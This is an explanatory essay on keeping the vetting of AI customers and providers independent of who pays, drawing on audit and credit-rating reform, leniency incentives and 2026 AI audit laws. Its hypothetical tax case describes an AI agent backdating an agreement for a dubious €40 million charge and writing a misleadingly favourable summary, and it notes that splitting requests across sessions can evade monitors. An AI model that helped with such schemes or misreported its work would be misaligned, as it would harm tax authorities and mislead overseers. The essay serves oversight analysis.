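# Keeping AI vetting independent of the customers being vetted: remedies from audit and credit-rating reform

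## How AI companies vet the customers who pay them

AI providers are companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that sell access to large AI models and set the models' safeguards. They also decide what customers may do with the models. Vetting means deciding whether a customer, a request or a use is acceptable. A model, a filter or a member of staff may make that decision. Because providers vet the customers who pay them, the worry is that they will be more lenient with those who pay most.

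Financial auditors and credit-rating agencies have had the same conflict of interest for decades. A company pays the auditor who judges its accounts, and a borrower usually pays the agency that rates its debt. Lawmakers rewrote the rules for both industries after large failures, and many of the remedies now proposed for AI come from those reforms.

### The safeguards, from written policy to closed account

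A safeguard is a refusal rule, filter, monitoring step or contract term that limits what customers can do with a model. Providers use several together, and the most basic is a written usage policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits inputs to the company's Claude models, including businesses that build Claude into their products, those products' users, and customers who buy through a cloud company or reseller. It bans illegal activity and a long list of specific uses, from weapons development to spam. It does not exclude any industry outright, so an arms manufacturer can presumably use Claude to run its payroll.

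The provider then trains the model by rewarding answers that decline prohibited requests and answers that help with permitted ones, until the model does both fairly reliably. A persistent user can still sometimes persuade the model to answer a prohibited request, so providers add filters, usually smaller models that read requests and outputs and block some of them. Filters make mistakes too, and Anthropic tells users that being blocked does not by itself mean they broke the policy.

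Monitoring is slower and covers more. A monitoring model reads another model's inputs, outputs or actions and flags prohibited use for staff to review. It can detect patterns that no single message reveals.

Identity checks mostly let known customers do more. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program and a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which customers can apply for adjusted safeguards. It may also tailor use restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining limits adequate. Both are customer-specific safeguard changes, in which a provider loosens, removes or adds a safeguard for one customer or class of customers.

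Anthropic's last resort is to act against the customer's account. It reserves the right to warn a user, or to throttle, limit, suspend or terminate access. According to ConductAtlas, an earlier version of the policy listed only throttling, suspension and termination, so Anthropic has since added milder options. The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals in that period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans. The January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year, so the number rose nearly eightfold. These totals don't separate throwaway free accounts from corporate ones, so they are very weak evidence of how Anthropic treats a client worth millions of dollars a year.

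### One doubtful request

In an invented case, a manufacturing group with subsidiaries in many countries spends $15 million a year with an AI provider. Its tax department uses an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with access to the company's software. An employee tells the agent to bill the group's most profitable factory €40 million for "management services" from a subsidiary in a low-tax country, draw up a service agreement dated last January, post the entries in the ledger and prepare the tax return.

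Corporate groups routinely charge their subsidiaries for services, which is legal if the services are real and the price is fair. But the agent can see from the payroll that the subsidiary has two employees. This could be fraud, aggressive planning that a good tax lawyer would defend, or a clumsy record of work that people elsewhere in the group really did.

The provider's first chance to refuse the client was at sign-up. Staff checked that the company existed, was not under sanctions and wanted the model for accounting, and they found no reason to refuse.

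The provider's policy, if it resembles Anthropic's, bans fraudulent schemes, falsified financial records and any breach of applicable law. Those bans would rule out the scheme if it is fraud, but nobody has established that it is. Anthropic's policy also requires a qualified person to review certain high-risk advice before anyone relies on it. For tax, this covers only "advising an individual on their own taxes" or preparing that individual's return. A corporation's taxes fall outside the rule, so the policy does not require a tax professional to review the €40 million.

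The agent itself might refuse outright, ask for evidence that the services took place, prepare the invoice but decline to backdate the agreement, or do everything it was told. Its response depends largely on how the employee presents the request. If the employee splits it over four sessions, each piece looks like ordinary bookkeeping. The client may also have given the agent standing instructions that truthfully describe everyone in the department as a trained tax specialist, which makes the request look more legitimate than it is.

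A real-time filter built to catch malware or pathogens would probably not flag an invoice. Anthropic describes its real-time safeguards as covering select domains, and the two verification programs it names concern cybersecurity and the life sciences.

Monitoring has a better chance of detecting the problem. A monitoring model that reads all four sessions could connect the payroll data to the invoice and the date on the agreement, and flag them. The case then goes to a reviewer on the provider's safety staff, who can find out within a minute who the client is and what it spends. The reviewer can drop the matter, write to the client, restrict the agent or suspend the account. A legal opinion would take weeks, and a false accusation could drive the client away. If the client's account manager tries to intervene, it will be at this stage.

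Suppose the reviewer restricts the agent. The client objects that its lawyers have approved the structure, and asks the provider to stop the agent from second-guessing tax work. If the provider agrees, this customer-specific safeguard change applies to every later request from the client without anyone having to overrule a verdict.

The client's tax counsel, its auditor and the tax authority could also stop the scheme, and they all know more tax law than the provider does. That is a fair argument for leaving doubtful cases to them. But the agent now does work that junior accountants used to do, and any of those accountants might have refused.

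Commercial pressure can influence some of these steps more easily than others. The people who sign the contract, review the flag and answer the complaint know what the client pays. The agent and the filter normally receive no information about this, so commercial pressure can affect them only earlier, when staff decide how strict to make them.

### Why a gatekeeper should guard its reputation

Legal scholars call a private party that can stop misconduct by withholding its approval or service a gatekeeper. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers: The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy* (1986), the standard treatment of the idea, asks when the law should make gatekeepers liable for the wrongs they fail to prevent. It sets four conditions: ordinary penalties fail to deter the wrongdoers; the gatekeepers' own incentives are too weak; gatekeepers can prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever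 the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers; and legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The third condition is hard for AI providers to meet. A lawyer who refuses to sign an opinion can stop a deal that legally needs one, but a client refused by an AI provider may just go to another provider. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, describes customers that buy from both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as new models come out. According to the profile, customers can also use other suppliers to run Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

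In *Gatekeepers: The Professions and Corporate Governance* (2006), John Coffee examines why anyone trusted gatekeepers who are paid by their clients. The classic answer is that a gatekeeper with a broad enough client base should refuse to help any one client cheat, even if it cares only about money. Each of an auditor's clients pays partly for the auditor's good name, because investors believe accounts that a respected firm has signed. Helping one client cheat earns that client's fee but risks the fees of all the others.

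The energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Although this was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts. Enron collapsed in December 2001, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies the following year.

Coffee attributes this to two changes. Court rulings and legislation in the 1990s had made it harder for investors to sue auditors, so acquiescence had become less risky, and consulting had made it more lucrative. Individual partners also had different incentives from the firm as a whole. Enron was most of the job for the Houston partner who ran its audit. When Andersen's partners discussed in early 2001 whether to keep Enron as a client, they expected that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

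The rating agencies failed on a larger scale. Under the issuer-pays model, the borrower pays for the rating. A fairly small group of investment banks repeatedly brought the agencies mortgage-backed securities to rate, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try a competitor. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Concern for their reputations did little to restrain the agencies, because bad ratings took years to come to light and financial regulations obliged many investors to use ratings whatever they thought of the agencies.

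Reputation probably constrains AI providers even less than it constrains auditors and rating agencies. An auditor sells its verdict, while a provider sells the model's work, so each refusal takes something away from the product. No investor reads the provider's verdict on the €40 million invoice, and if the agent carries out the scheme, outsiders may never learn that an AI model was involved. The argument that reputation keeps providers careful is somewhat stronger where misuse does become public, because a provider known for safety has something to lose.

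### How much Anthropic depends on its customers

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has made figures available on one provider's reliance on its customers. The company filed its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26, 2026, and amended it a week later. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue for the first half of the year was $16.286 billion. About 80% of that came from business customers who pay by usage, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, and much of the revenue rests on contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with limited or no notice. Many unhappy customers could therefore move their work elsewhere quickly, without first threatening to leave.

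*Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. No single customer exceeded 10%, Sacra adds, and the top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two unnamed customers each made up 12%, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), a Chinese article on an earlier account of the prospectus.

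The trend is reassuring by Coffee's arithmetic, but a low share of the whole firm's revenue proves little, because Enron's share of Andersen's revenue was far smaller than any of these figures. The number of large customers may matter more. Rijo reports that approximately 250 customers each brought in over $10 million in the past twelve months, and presumably each has someone at Anthropic whose results for the year depend on keeping it happy. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of approximately 900%, which means that existing customers were spending around nine times what they had spent a year earlier. A provider that turns one away therefore loses this year's revenue and any growth in it, which was also how Andersen's partners looked at Enron.

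Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its income. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and has told investors that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet them. Kahn reports that it has been moving business customers into multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending in return for lower prices. These customers have less leverage, at least until renewal. Refusing one customer can also put off others. The company warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over use restrictions could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

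Customers whom Anthropic identified as violating its usage policy or commercial terms generated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). On revenue of $33.242 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic warned that stricter enforcement may affect its growth, without estimating when or by how much. Fried writes that some outside experts think much of the money came from distillation, in which customers query Claude on a huge scale to train their own models. The percentage alone does not show how much Anthropic earned from lenient enforcement, or whether it enforced its rules quickly or slowly, because a customer it caught and banned in March would still have added to the nine months' revenue.

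These numbers show that Anthropic depends on paying customers, but not that it bent a verdict for one. On paper, the company also has an unusual counterweight to that dependence. As a public benefit corporation, it must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its board. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this structure affects the decisions of a reviewer with a flagged tax return.

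### Two layers of vetting

Payment could distort a verdict at two separate layers of vetting. In the first, the provider vets its customers. The provider or its safety staff is the checker, meaning whoever gives the verdict, and the customer is the checked party. In the second, an outside body vets the provider, which becomes the checked party. If the provider also hires and pays that body, the second layer has the same flaw as the first, because the checked party pays the checker.

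Most proposals made in 2026 address the second layer, including laws to license independent verification organizations (IVOs). These are private bodies that would certify AI developers. They would help with the first layer only if they examined it too. An outside auditor could confirm that a model refuses to help with biological weapons without checking whether the manufacturing group's complaint got the agent's tax safeguards switched off. To find that out, the auditor would need to see individual verdicts and know which customers they concerned.

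The remedies fall into several groups. The mildest would have governments license auditors, whom providers would still choose and pay. Other proposals would have a regulator assign the checker and a common fund pay it, or would have users or insurers pay. A third party could also run a monitoring model within the first layer, checking customers' requests or agents' actions as they happen. Firewalls within the provider would bar revenue staff from influencing or paying those who give verdicts. Rotation would replace the individual checker, or the whole firm, after a fixed term. Disclosure rules would let the provider change safeguards for particular customers but require it to report doing so.

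## What independence means and how payment erodes it

Accountants' codes of ethics distinguish two kinds of independence. A checker is independent in fact (the codes now say "of mind") if only the evidence affects its verdict. It is independent in appearance if an outsider who knew the circumstances would have no good reason to think otherwise. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which reproduces the profession's international code, requires auditors to have both. Accountants judge appearances by asking what a "reasonable and informed third party" would conclude, and ICAEW's *Code of Ethics* (2026) requires the British accountancy body's members to apply this test.

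An auditor can be independent in mind but not in appearance, or the reverse. Someone who owns shares in a client may still judge its accounts honestly, and someone with no financial tie may go easy on a finance director they like. Regulators mostly write rules about appearance, because they can check who pays whom but not what an auditor was thinking. The remedies therefore change the checker's circumstances in the hope that its judgments will improve.

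Proposals for AI follow the same approach. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a plan for outside audits of the leading AI developers, recommends that a lead auditor hold no direct equity in the company under audit and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. A complete ban would be hard to staff, since many experts in the field own such shares. The plan treats revenue from a client as "material" when it could reasonably be seen as threatening the auditor's independence. This is the appearance test again, with no numerical limit. *Does Size Matter?* (Reynolds and Francis, 2000) cites an Australian auditing standard that did suggest a number, limiting any one client to 15% of an office's fees.

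### Six channels of influence

Payment is only one way a checked party can influence its checker. The table lists six, for both layers of vetting.

| Channel | A provider vets its customer | An outside auditor vets the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the checker | The customer, by choosing a provider | The provider, unless a regulator assigns the auditor |
| Who pays | The customer | Usually the provider |
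| Who can end the contract | The customer, often at short notice | Usually the provider |
| What else the checker sells | The model's work itself, plus support and custom engineering | Perhaps consulting or security testing |
| What the checker may see | Requests and outputs, but little of the customer's wider business | Whatever records the provider must or chooses to hand over |
| What tools the two share | The monitoring model may belong to the same family as the agent | The auditor may use the provider's own model to read the logs |

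Whoever pays the auditor usually also selects it, but a regulator could pick the auditor and still send the company the bill. The right to end the contract matters most when the company being checked learns the verdict before it is final. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2015) quotes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as saying that rating agencies typically earned their fee only if they issued the rating. A bank that took its deal elsewhere before the rating was issued owed little or nothing.

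When a checker also sells its client other services, the client has a second way to reward it, and those services can also commit the checker to a conclusion in advance. For a fee, a rating agency will assess what rating a company would have after a merger it is considering. In 2001 the chief executive of the rating agency Fitch said it had declined to offer this service because an agency that had guaranteed a company a top rating would find it harder to change its mind. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) reports the remark and adds that Fitch started selling such assessments the next year.

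Commercial staff can also influence the criteria that a checker applies to everyone. Efing and Hau quote a 2004 memorandum that gave managers in charge of client relationships a role in discussing rating criteria. The US Justice Department later used it in its case against the rating agency S&P. An analyst could then apply the criteria honestly and still produce the rating that a client wanted. The equivalent in an AI company would be a sales team with a say in how sensitive a filter should be.

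The last two channels don't depend on payment. A checker that sees only a selection of the records can miss a violation even when it is trying to find one. A monitoring model that makes the same mistakes as the model it checks can also miss violations.

### When leniency pays

Suppose a checker has found a bad case, such as false accounts or a customer that uses a model for fraud. If it cares only about money, it passes the case when

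V × d > q × L

where V is the value of the future fees it expects from the client, d is the added chance of losing them if it is strict, q is the chance that someone catches its leniency, and L is what it loses if that happens.

Take V = $10 million, d = 0.3, q = 0.05 and L = $20 million. Strictness then costs the checker $3 million on average and leniency costs it $1 million, so it passes the case. Changing one term at a time, strictness starts to pay once V falls below about $3.3 million, d below 0.1, q rises above 0.15, or L above $60 million. Each remedy works on at least one of these terms:

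| Remedy | Term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| A license that the government can withdraw | L | If the license is worth $50m, L is $70m and q × L rises to $3.5m |
| A regulator assigns the checker and a common fund pays | d | The client can no longer dismiss a strict checker, so d falls towards zero |
| Back-checks | q | Re-inspecting one case in five, if it always exposes leniency, raises q to 0.24 and q × L to $4.8m |
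| Users or insurers pay | V, d | The fees come from people whom leniency harms, so strictness may even win business |
| A third party runs the monitoring model | q | A second set of records makes leniency by the provider easier to catch; the third party has its own V and d |
| A firewall | V | A reviewer whose pay and prospects don't depend on sales has a V near zero, though the company's is still $10m |
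| Rotation | V, q | A checker with one year and $1m of fees left risks only $0.3m by being strict, and its successor may find the bad case |
| Disclosure | q | Outsiders can see which customers got different safeguards and ask why |

The incentive to be lenient is stronger with the invented manufacturing group, which wanted an AI agent to bill €40 million for doubtful services. The group spends $15 million a year with the provider. If the provider expects three more years of this revenue and half is profit, V is $22.5 million. If a strict verdict adds even a 10% chance of losing the client, its expected cost is $2.25 million. Outsiders would rarely learn that an AI model drew up the paperwork, so suppose q is 1%. Leniency is then more profitable unless getting caught would cost the provider more than $225 million. These inputs are guesses, but when q is this small, L must be very large for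 strictness to make financial sense.

V and L can also fall on different people. At Arthur Andersen, the partner who ran Enron's audit had the most to lose by being strict, while the other partners bore most of L.

The formula assumes the checker knows the case is bad, but most cases that matter are ambiguous. A checker who wants to keep a client tends to read ambiguous evidence in the client's favor and sincerely believe the result. Raising L does less against this bias than against deliberate leniency, because people don't weigh the penalty for a mistake they don't know they are making. Removing the reason to please the client should help with both. The formula also omits professional pride. Plenty of auditors refuse to sign bad accounts even when signing would pay, and because the formula leaves them out, it predicts far more fraud than there is. It also ignores the delay between earning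 fees and being penalized. S&P settled the Justice Department's case for $1.375 billion in February 2015, about a decade after the boom in which it had earned the fees.

### Whether valuable clients get better verdicts

If fees make evaluators lenient, clients who pay more should get better verdicts than they deserve. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, which summarizes a study of Moody's ratings, reports that mortgage-backed and similar securities were the agency's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008 and defaulted unusually often for their ratings. This pattern fits, but the securities were also hard to rate. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) recounts the agencies' argument that their errors were confined to these products and came from the products' complexity. A fair test has to separate the effect of the fees from the difficulty of rating the products.

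Efing and Hau did this by comparing agencies that rated the same issuer. Their data cover mortgage- and asset-backed securities from 1999 to 2011. For each deal, they added up the face value of everything the agency rated for that issuer in the surrounding 12 months. The totals varied a lot between agencies. Over the whole period, Bank of America brought S&P $157 billion of securities to rate and Fitch $89 billion.

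They then converted each deal's ratings into a single number, the average interest margin that investors demanded for securities with those ratings. A lower margin means a better rating. The final sample had 672 deals and 1,404 deal-agency pairs. They controlled for each deal's risk, including the share of the underlying loans at least 90 days overdue about nine months after the deal closed. They also controlled for the issuer's identity, so an issuer's general reputation or skill can't explain the result.

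When an issuer's business with an agency was one standard deviation larger (roughly four times as large), the agency's ratings implied a margin 41% lower. That is about 4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) off an average of 10, or about $830,000 a year in interest on the average deal of $2.08 billion. The 41% is a change in logarithms read as a percentage, and the exact reduction is closer to a third. The effect was larger for complicated deals and during the boom of 2004 to 2006, when defaults were rare and a generous rating was unlikely to embarrass anyone (q in the formula was low).

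Causation could run partly the other way, with generous ratings attracting fees, because an issuer may take more of its business to whichever agency already favors its kind of deal. That would still be a problem of payment and selection, but it could happen without any analyst giving in to pressure. The sample is also mostly European, with only 52 North American deals.

He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage-backed securities from issuers with a large market share. This suggests that some investors suspected at the time that rating agencies favored large issuers with inflated ratings. The evidence is weaker than Efing and Hau's, because large issuers may differ from small ones in ways unrelated to their rating agencies.

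The evidence from India is harder to attribute to other causes. In 2010 the country's securities regulator made rating agencies disclose how much of their income from each client came from services other than ratings. Baghai and Becker used these disclosures to build a sample of 26,760 observations for 2010 to 2015, each covering one firm, one agency and one year. In 1,165 of them, the firm also bought other services from the agency. They compared the ratings that different agencies gave the same firm in the same year. Agencies that sold the firm other services rated it about 0.3 notches higher than agencies that did not (a notch is one step on the scale, such as from A to A+). When agencies gave a firm different ratings and at least one rating was just below a threshold that matters to regulators and lenders, the gap was about a whole notch.

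Firms that a rating agency also advised defaulted about one percentage point more often in the following year than other firms with the same rating, against an average default rate of 3.8%. If the agency's better knowledge of its clients' strengths explained their ratings, they should have defaulted no more often than the others. These were ordinary loans and bonds, so complexity doesn't excuse the ratings.

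The median payment for other services was only about 0.52 million rupees, or less than $8,000. An agency would be unlikely to risk its reputation for that, so the formula explains this result poorly if V is only the consulting fee. The payments may indicate a wider relationship with the client, or the bias may have been unconscious. Baghai and Becker also suggest that consulting may have taught clients how to game the agencies' rating models. They found no evidence that anyone sold a rating outright. The agencies already had firewalls between their rating and consulting businesses, but these evidently did not remove the favorable treatment.

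Auditors look better than rating agencies on this test. Reynolds and Francis studied US companies audited by the largest accounting firms, using fiscal 1996 accounts. No single client matters much to a worldwide firm, so they measured how important each client was to the local office that ran its audit. They first examined 2,439 companies with losses or negative operating cash flow, 224 of which received a warning from their auditors that they might not survive the coming year. Auditors often lose a client after giving such a warning, so if fees bought leniency, important clients should have received fewer warnings. After controls for financial distress, they received slightly more, though the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.06).

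A second test, on 4,952 companies, gave a clearer result. It used accruals, the accounting entries through which managers can move profit from one year to another. The more important the client, the smaller its accruals, which suggests that auditors gave it less room to make its earnings look better. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite this study and a later one, Li (2009), for the finding that auditors are stricter with clients that are large relative to the audit office.

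Reynolds and Francis attribute this to the risk of lawsuits and damage to the auditor's reputation, which grows with the client's size. They note that a claim for 10% of General Motors' market value would have exceeded the worldwide annual revenue of any of the big accounting firms. In the formula, a larger client raises both L and V, and for these auditors the effect on L seems to have been stronger.

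There are two reasons for caution about this study. First, Reynolds and Francis measured a client's importance by dividing the logarithm of its sales by the sum of the logarithms for all the office's listed clients. If an office has ten such clients, one with sales of $10 billion and nine with $50 million each, the largest accounts for 96% of their combined sales but only 14% on this measure. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many clients the office has, and barely reflects whether one client dominates it, which is the case people worry about. The result did hold when they dropped the offices with the fewest and the most clients. Second, they had no data on consulting fees.

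Francis sent the paper to the SEC in September 2000, as evidence on a proposal to stop auditors from selling consulting to the companies they audit. Francis signed the letter as KPMG Distinguished Research Professor, and KPMG was one of the five firms that the proposal would have restricted. The title has no bearing on whether the results are right, but a reasonable and informed third party might have questioned Francis's independence.

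The most plausible way to reconcile the two sets of findings is that whether checkers favor valuable clients depends on how much they stand to lose by being lenient. Investors could sue an auditor whose large client collapsed, while the rating agencies faced little comparable threat during the boom. An AI provider that vets its customers is probably closer to the rating agencies, because its q is so small that a bigger customer raises V without raising q × L by much.

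Nobody seems to have tested this on AI providers. Baghai and Becker's design would work here because many businesses buy from two providers at once. A researcher with access to both providers could compare how they treat similar requests from the same customer, then check whether the more lenient one earns more from that customer.

### Grading independence on three axes

Under professional codes, independence is a yes-or-no question that depends mainly on people and money. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too coarse for audits of AI agents, especially when the auditor also uses AI. They propose grading an audit from 0 to 3 on three axes: principal, substrate and evidence. The principal is whoever controls the auditor. The substrate is the technical components a system depends on (its model, training data, tools,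 filters and hosting). The evidence axis concerns who could have altered the records unnoticed.

| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organization | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the provider controls |
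| 2 | An outside organization that the checked party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and tools, with at most a shared cloud | Signed records with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, and a separate route to the data | Records from a secure environment that also exposes fabrication at the source |

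The audit reports all three grades, and its overall grade is the lowest of them. If the auditor or the party being checked won't disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade can't exceed 1.

In Ghanem and Al-Bander's most striking case, a regulator appoints the auditor, but the auditor runs the checked party's own model on logs that the checked party reports about itself. The audit scores 3 for principal, 0 for substrate and 0 for evidence, so its overall score is 0. Suppose such an auditor examined the manufacturing group's tax agent, which had written in its summary that the management services were genuine and the agreement was in order. The auditor would give the summary to another copy of the same model, which would find it convincing for the same reasons the first copy did. The auditor would then approve a backdated agreement, although it had no financial reason to be lenient.

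The argument for taking the lowest grade is that someone who wants an undeserved pass needs only one weakness, which an average would hide. They can buy the auditor, exploit a blind spot that the two models share, or doctor the records, and strength on the other two axes won't stop them.

Ghanem and Al-Bander quantify the scheme by multiplying the chance that an auditor catches a fault the agent missed by the chance that it then reports the fault. The result is zero if the records could not show the fault. They assume that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, an outside firm paid by the client 90%, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party 100%. If the auditor uses a second agent from the same model family, the chance of a catch is 9.9%, so an internal team detects and reports 5.9% of the faults its records could show, and an outside firm 8.9%. An internal team with different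 technology and tamper-proof records detects and reports 51.6% of even the faults it handles worst.

Ghanem and Al-Bander calculated all these detection rates from parameters they chose, and they say clearly that they did not measure any real audit. Under other plausible parameters, the 5.9% rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%.

The assumption about payment is the most doubtful. Replacing an auditor paid by the client with one appointed and paid by a third party raises reporting only from 90% to 100%, so payment can't do much harm in the model. In the leniency example above, a checker that wants to keep its $10 million client reports nothing. The randomized trial of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat also suggests that who selects and pays the checker can matter far more than the model assumes. Ghanem and Al-Bander conclude that a different substrate, even for an internal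 team, is worth roughly six times as much as an outside auditor on a shared substrate. That may be true of honest mistakes, but it is not evidence that payment matters less than technology.

The scale also measures financial dependence coarsely. An auditor that earns 1% of its revenue from the checked party gets the same grade of 2 for principal as one that earns 60% and also sells it consulting. Using the lowest grade as the overall grade can also mislead. The internal team with different technology gets an overall grade of 1, yet in the model it outperforms an audit graded 2 on every axis, which catches and reports 45.8% of the faults it handles worst. Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge this, so they want auditors to publish all three grades.

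Ghanem and Al-Bander designed the scale for audits of agents, but it can also roughly describe the first layer. A provider that checks its own agent with another of its models, using logs it controls, would score 1 for principal, 0 or 1 for substrate and 1 for evidence. Hiring an outside auditor would raise the overall grade only if the auditor also brought its own tools and got better records.

Even a 3 for evidence guarantees only that nobody tampered with the records, not that they are complete. A provider could give its auditor authentic logs of consumer traffic and leave out its largest business customers. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to come with a statement of what population it covers, what it excludes and why, and whether the collection finished. For an audit of how a provider vets its customers, that statement would have to show whether the logs include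 the customers whose safeguards the provider had loosened.

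## Licensed auditors that AI companies choose and pay

Most of what American lawmakers and AI companies have agreed on in 2026 would score a 2 on Ghanem and Al-Bander's principal axis. Under this arrangement, the AI company chooses and pays an outside auditor, while a government licenses or supervises auditors to keep them honest. The US has regulated the auditors of listed companies in roughly this way since 2002, when the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. This remedy belongs to the second layer, and the provider still vets its own customers.

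A license raises L, the cost of getting caught, but it doesn't change d, because a provider can still drop a strict auditor. In the earlier example, a $50 million license made strictness only slightly more profitable than leniency. If the chance of getting caught fell from 5% to 4%, the expected penalty would drop to $2.8 million, less than the $3 million in expected lost fees, and leniency would again be more profitable. So licensing works only if the license is valuable and somebody inspects the auditors often enough.

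### The state laws

California enacted two AI audit laws on September 9, 2026. The better known, SB 813, creates a state designation for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of the bill, lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs, as the bill's source.

The bill shrank a lot as legislators revised it, and they dropped all of the provisions described here. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the successive versions, shows that the bill began as a trade between the state and AI developers. The attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms, and the certifiers would have withdrawn certification from models that fell short. In return, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved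 otherwise. The California Assembly's *SB 813* analysis describes a later version, in which a state commission would have written a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard" for audits.

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may take money from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but the fee can't depend on the result. The IVO must be independent of that company in its operations and management, and it must report changes in its funding every year. The agency must consider whether financial ties affect the IVO's judgment, but the law itself doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one provider or require a provider to change auditors after a fixed term.

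The law also makes hiring an IVO optional for developers. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes it as a voluntary framework. This matters for L because an IVO's income from audits depends on what providers choose to spend, and an IVO known for strictness may lose their business. Providers do have one legal reason to buy an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, a court may treat the audit as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence.

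The companion law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who sells audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029 these auditors must register with the state, which can investigate complaints about them, remove them from the register and refer them to the attorney general. They may not audit a company if they have an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Earlier versions also barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. According to the legislature's digest, the final version only stops auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company while the audit is under way. Auditors can still apply for a job there once the report is signed, which gives those who hope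 to do so a reason to be lenient during the audit.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, arguing that a register without clear standards would produce audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust", Citizen Portal reports. The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but its objection is fair because California has told auditors to register before anyone has settled what a good AI audit consists of.

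Unlike California, Illinois makes audits compulsory. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers (those that build the most capable models) to get an independent audit every year, and sets rules for access to the results and their publication. Because the duty falls on developers, they presumably also choose and pay the auditors. Virginia has so far only told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing scheme, which could reach legislators as a bill in early 2027. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a subtitle on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers.

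The Transparency Coalition, which lobbied for several of these laws, correctly cites Arthur Andersen's collapse as proof that one fraud can destroy an audit firm. But that risk didn't stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a two-page accord on AI safety. It has four layers (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company sets up internal controls on its models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of independent directors receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no legal duties, though it says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that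 the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Free Press Journal's *Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes the clause on auditors, which says each company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Audits of very different quality could therefore satisfy the accord. For example, a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to assess them, agree on a narrow scope and publish the favorable result.

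Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would gain from a rule that favored accredited firms. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), written by a professional auditor who would also gain from such a rule, argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. I expect people in this position to want rules, but they are probably right about the price competition. Careful audits cost more, and if careless ones also satisfy the accord, a provider has little financial reason to pay the difference.

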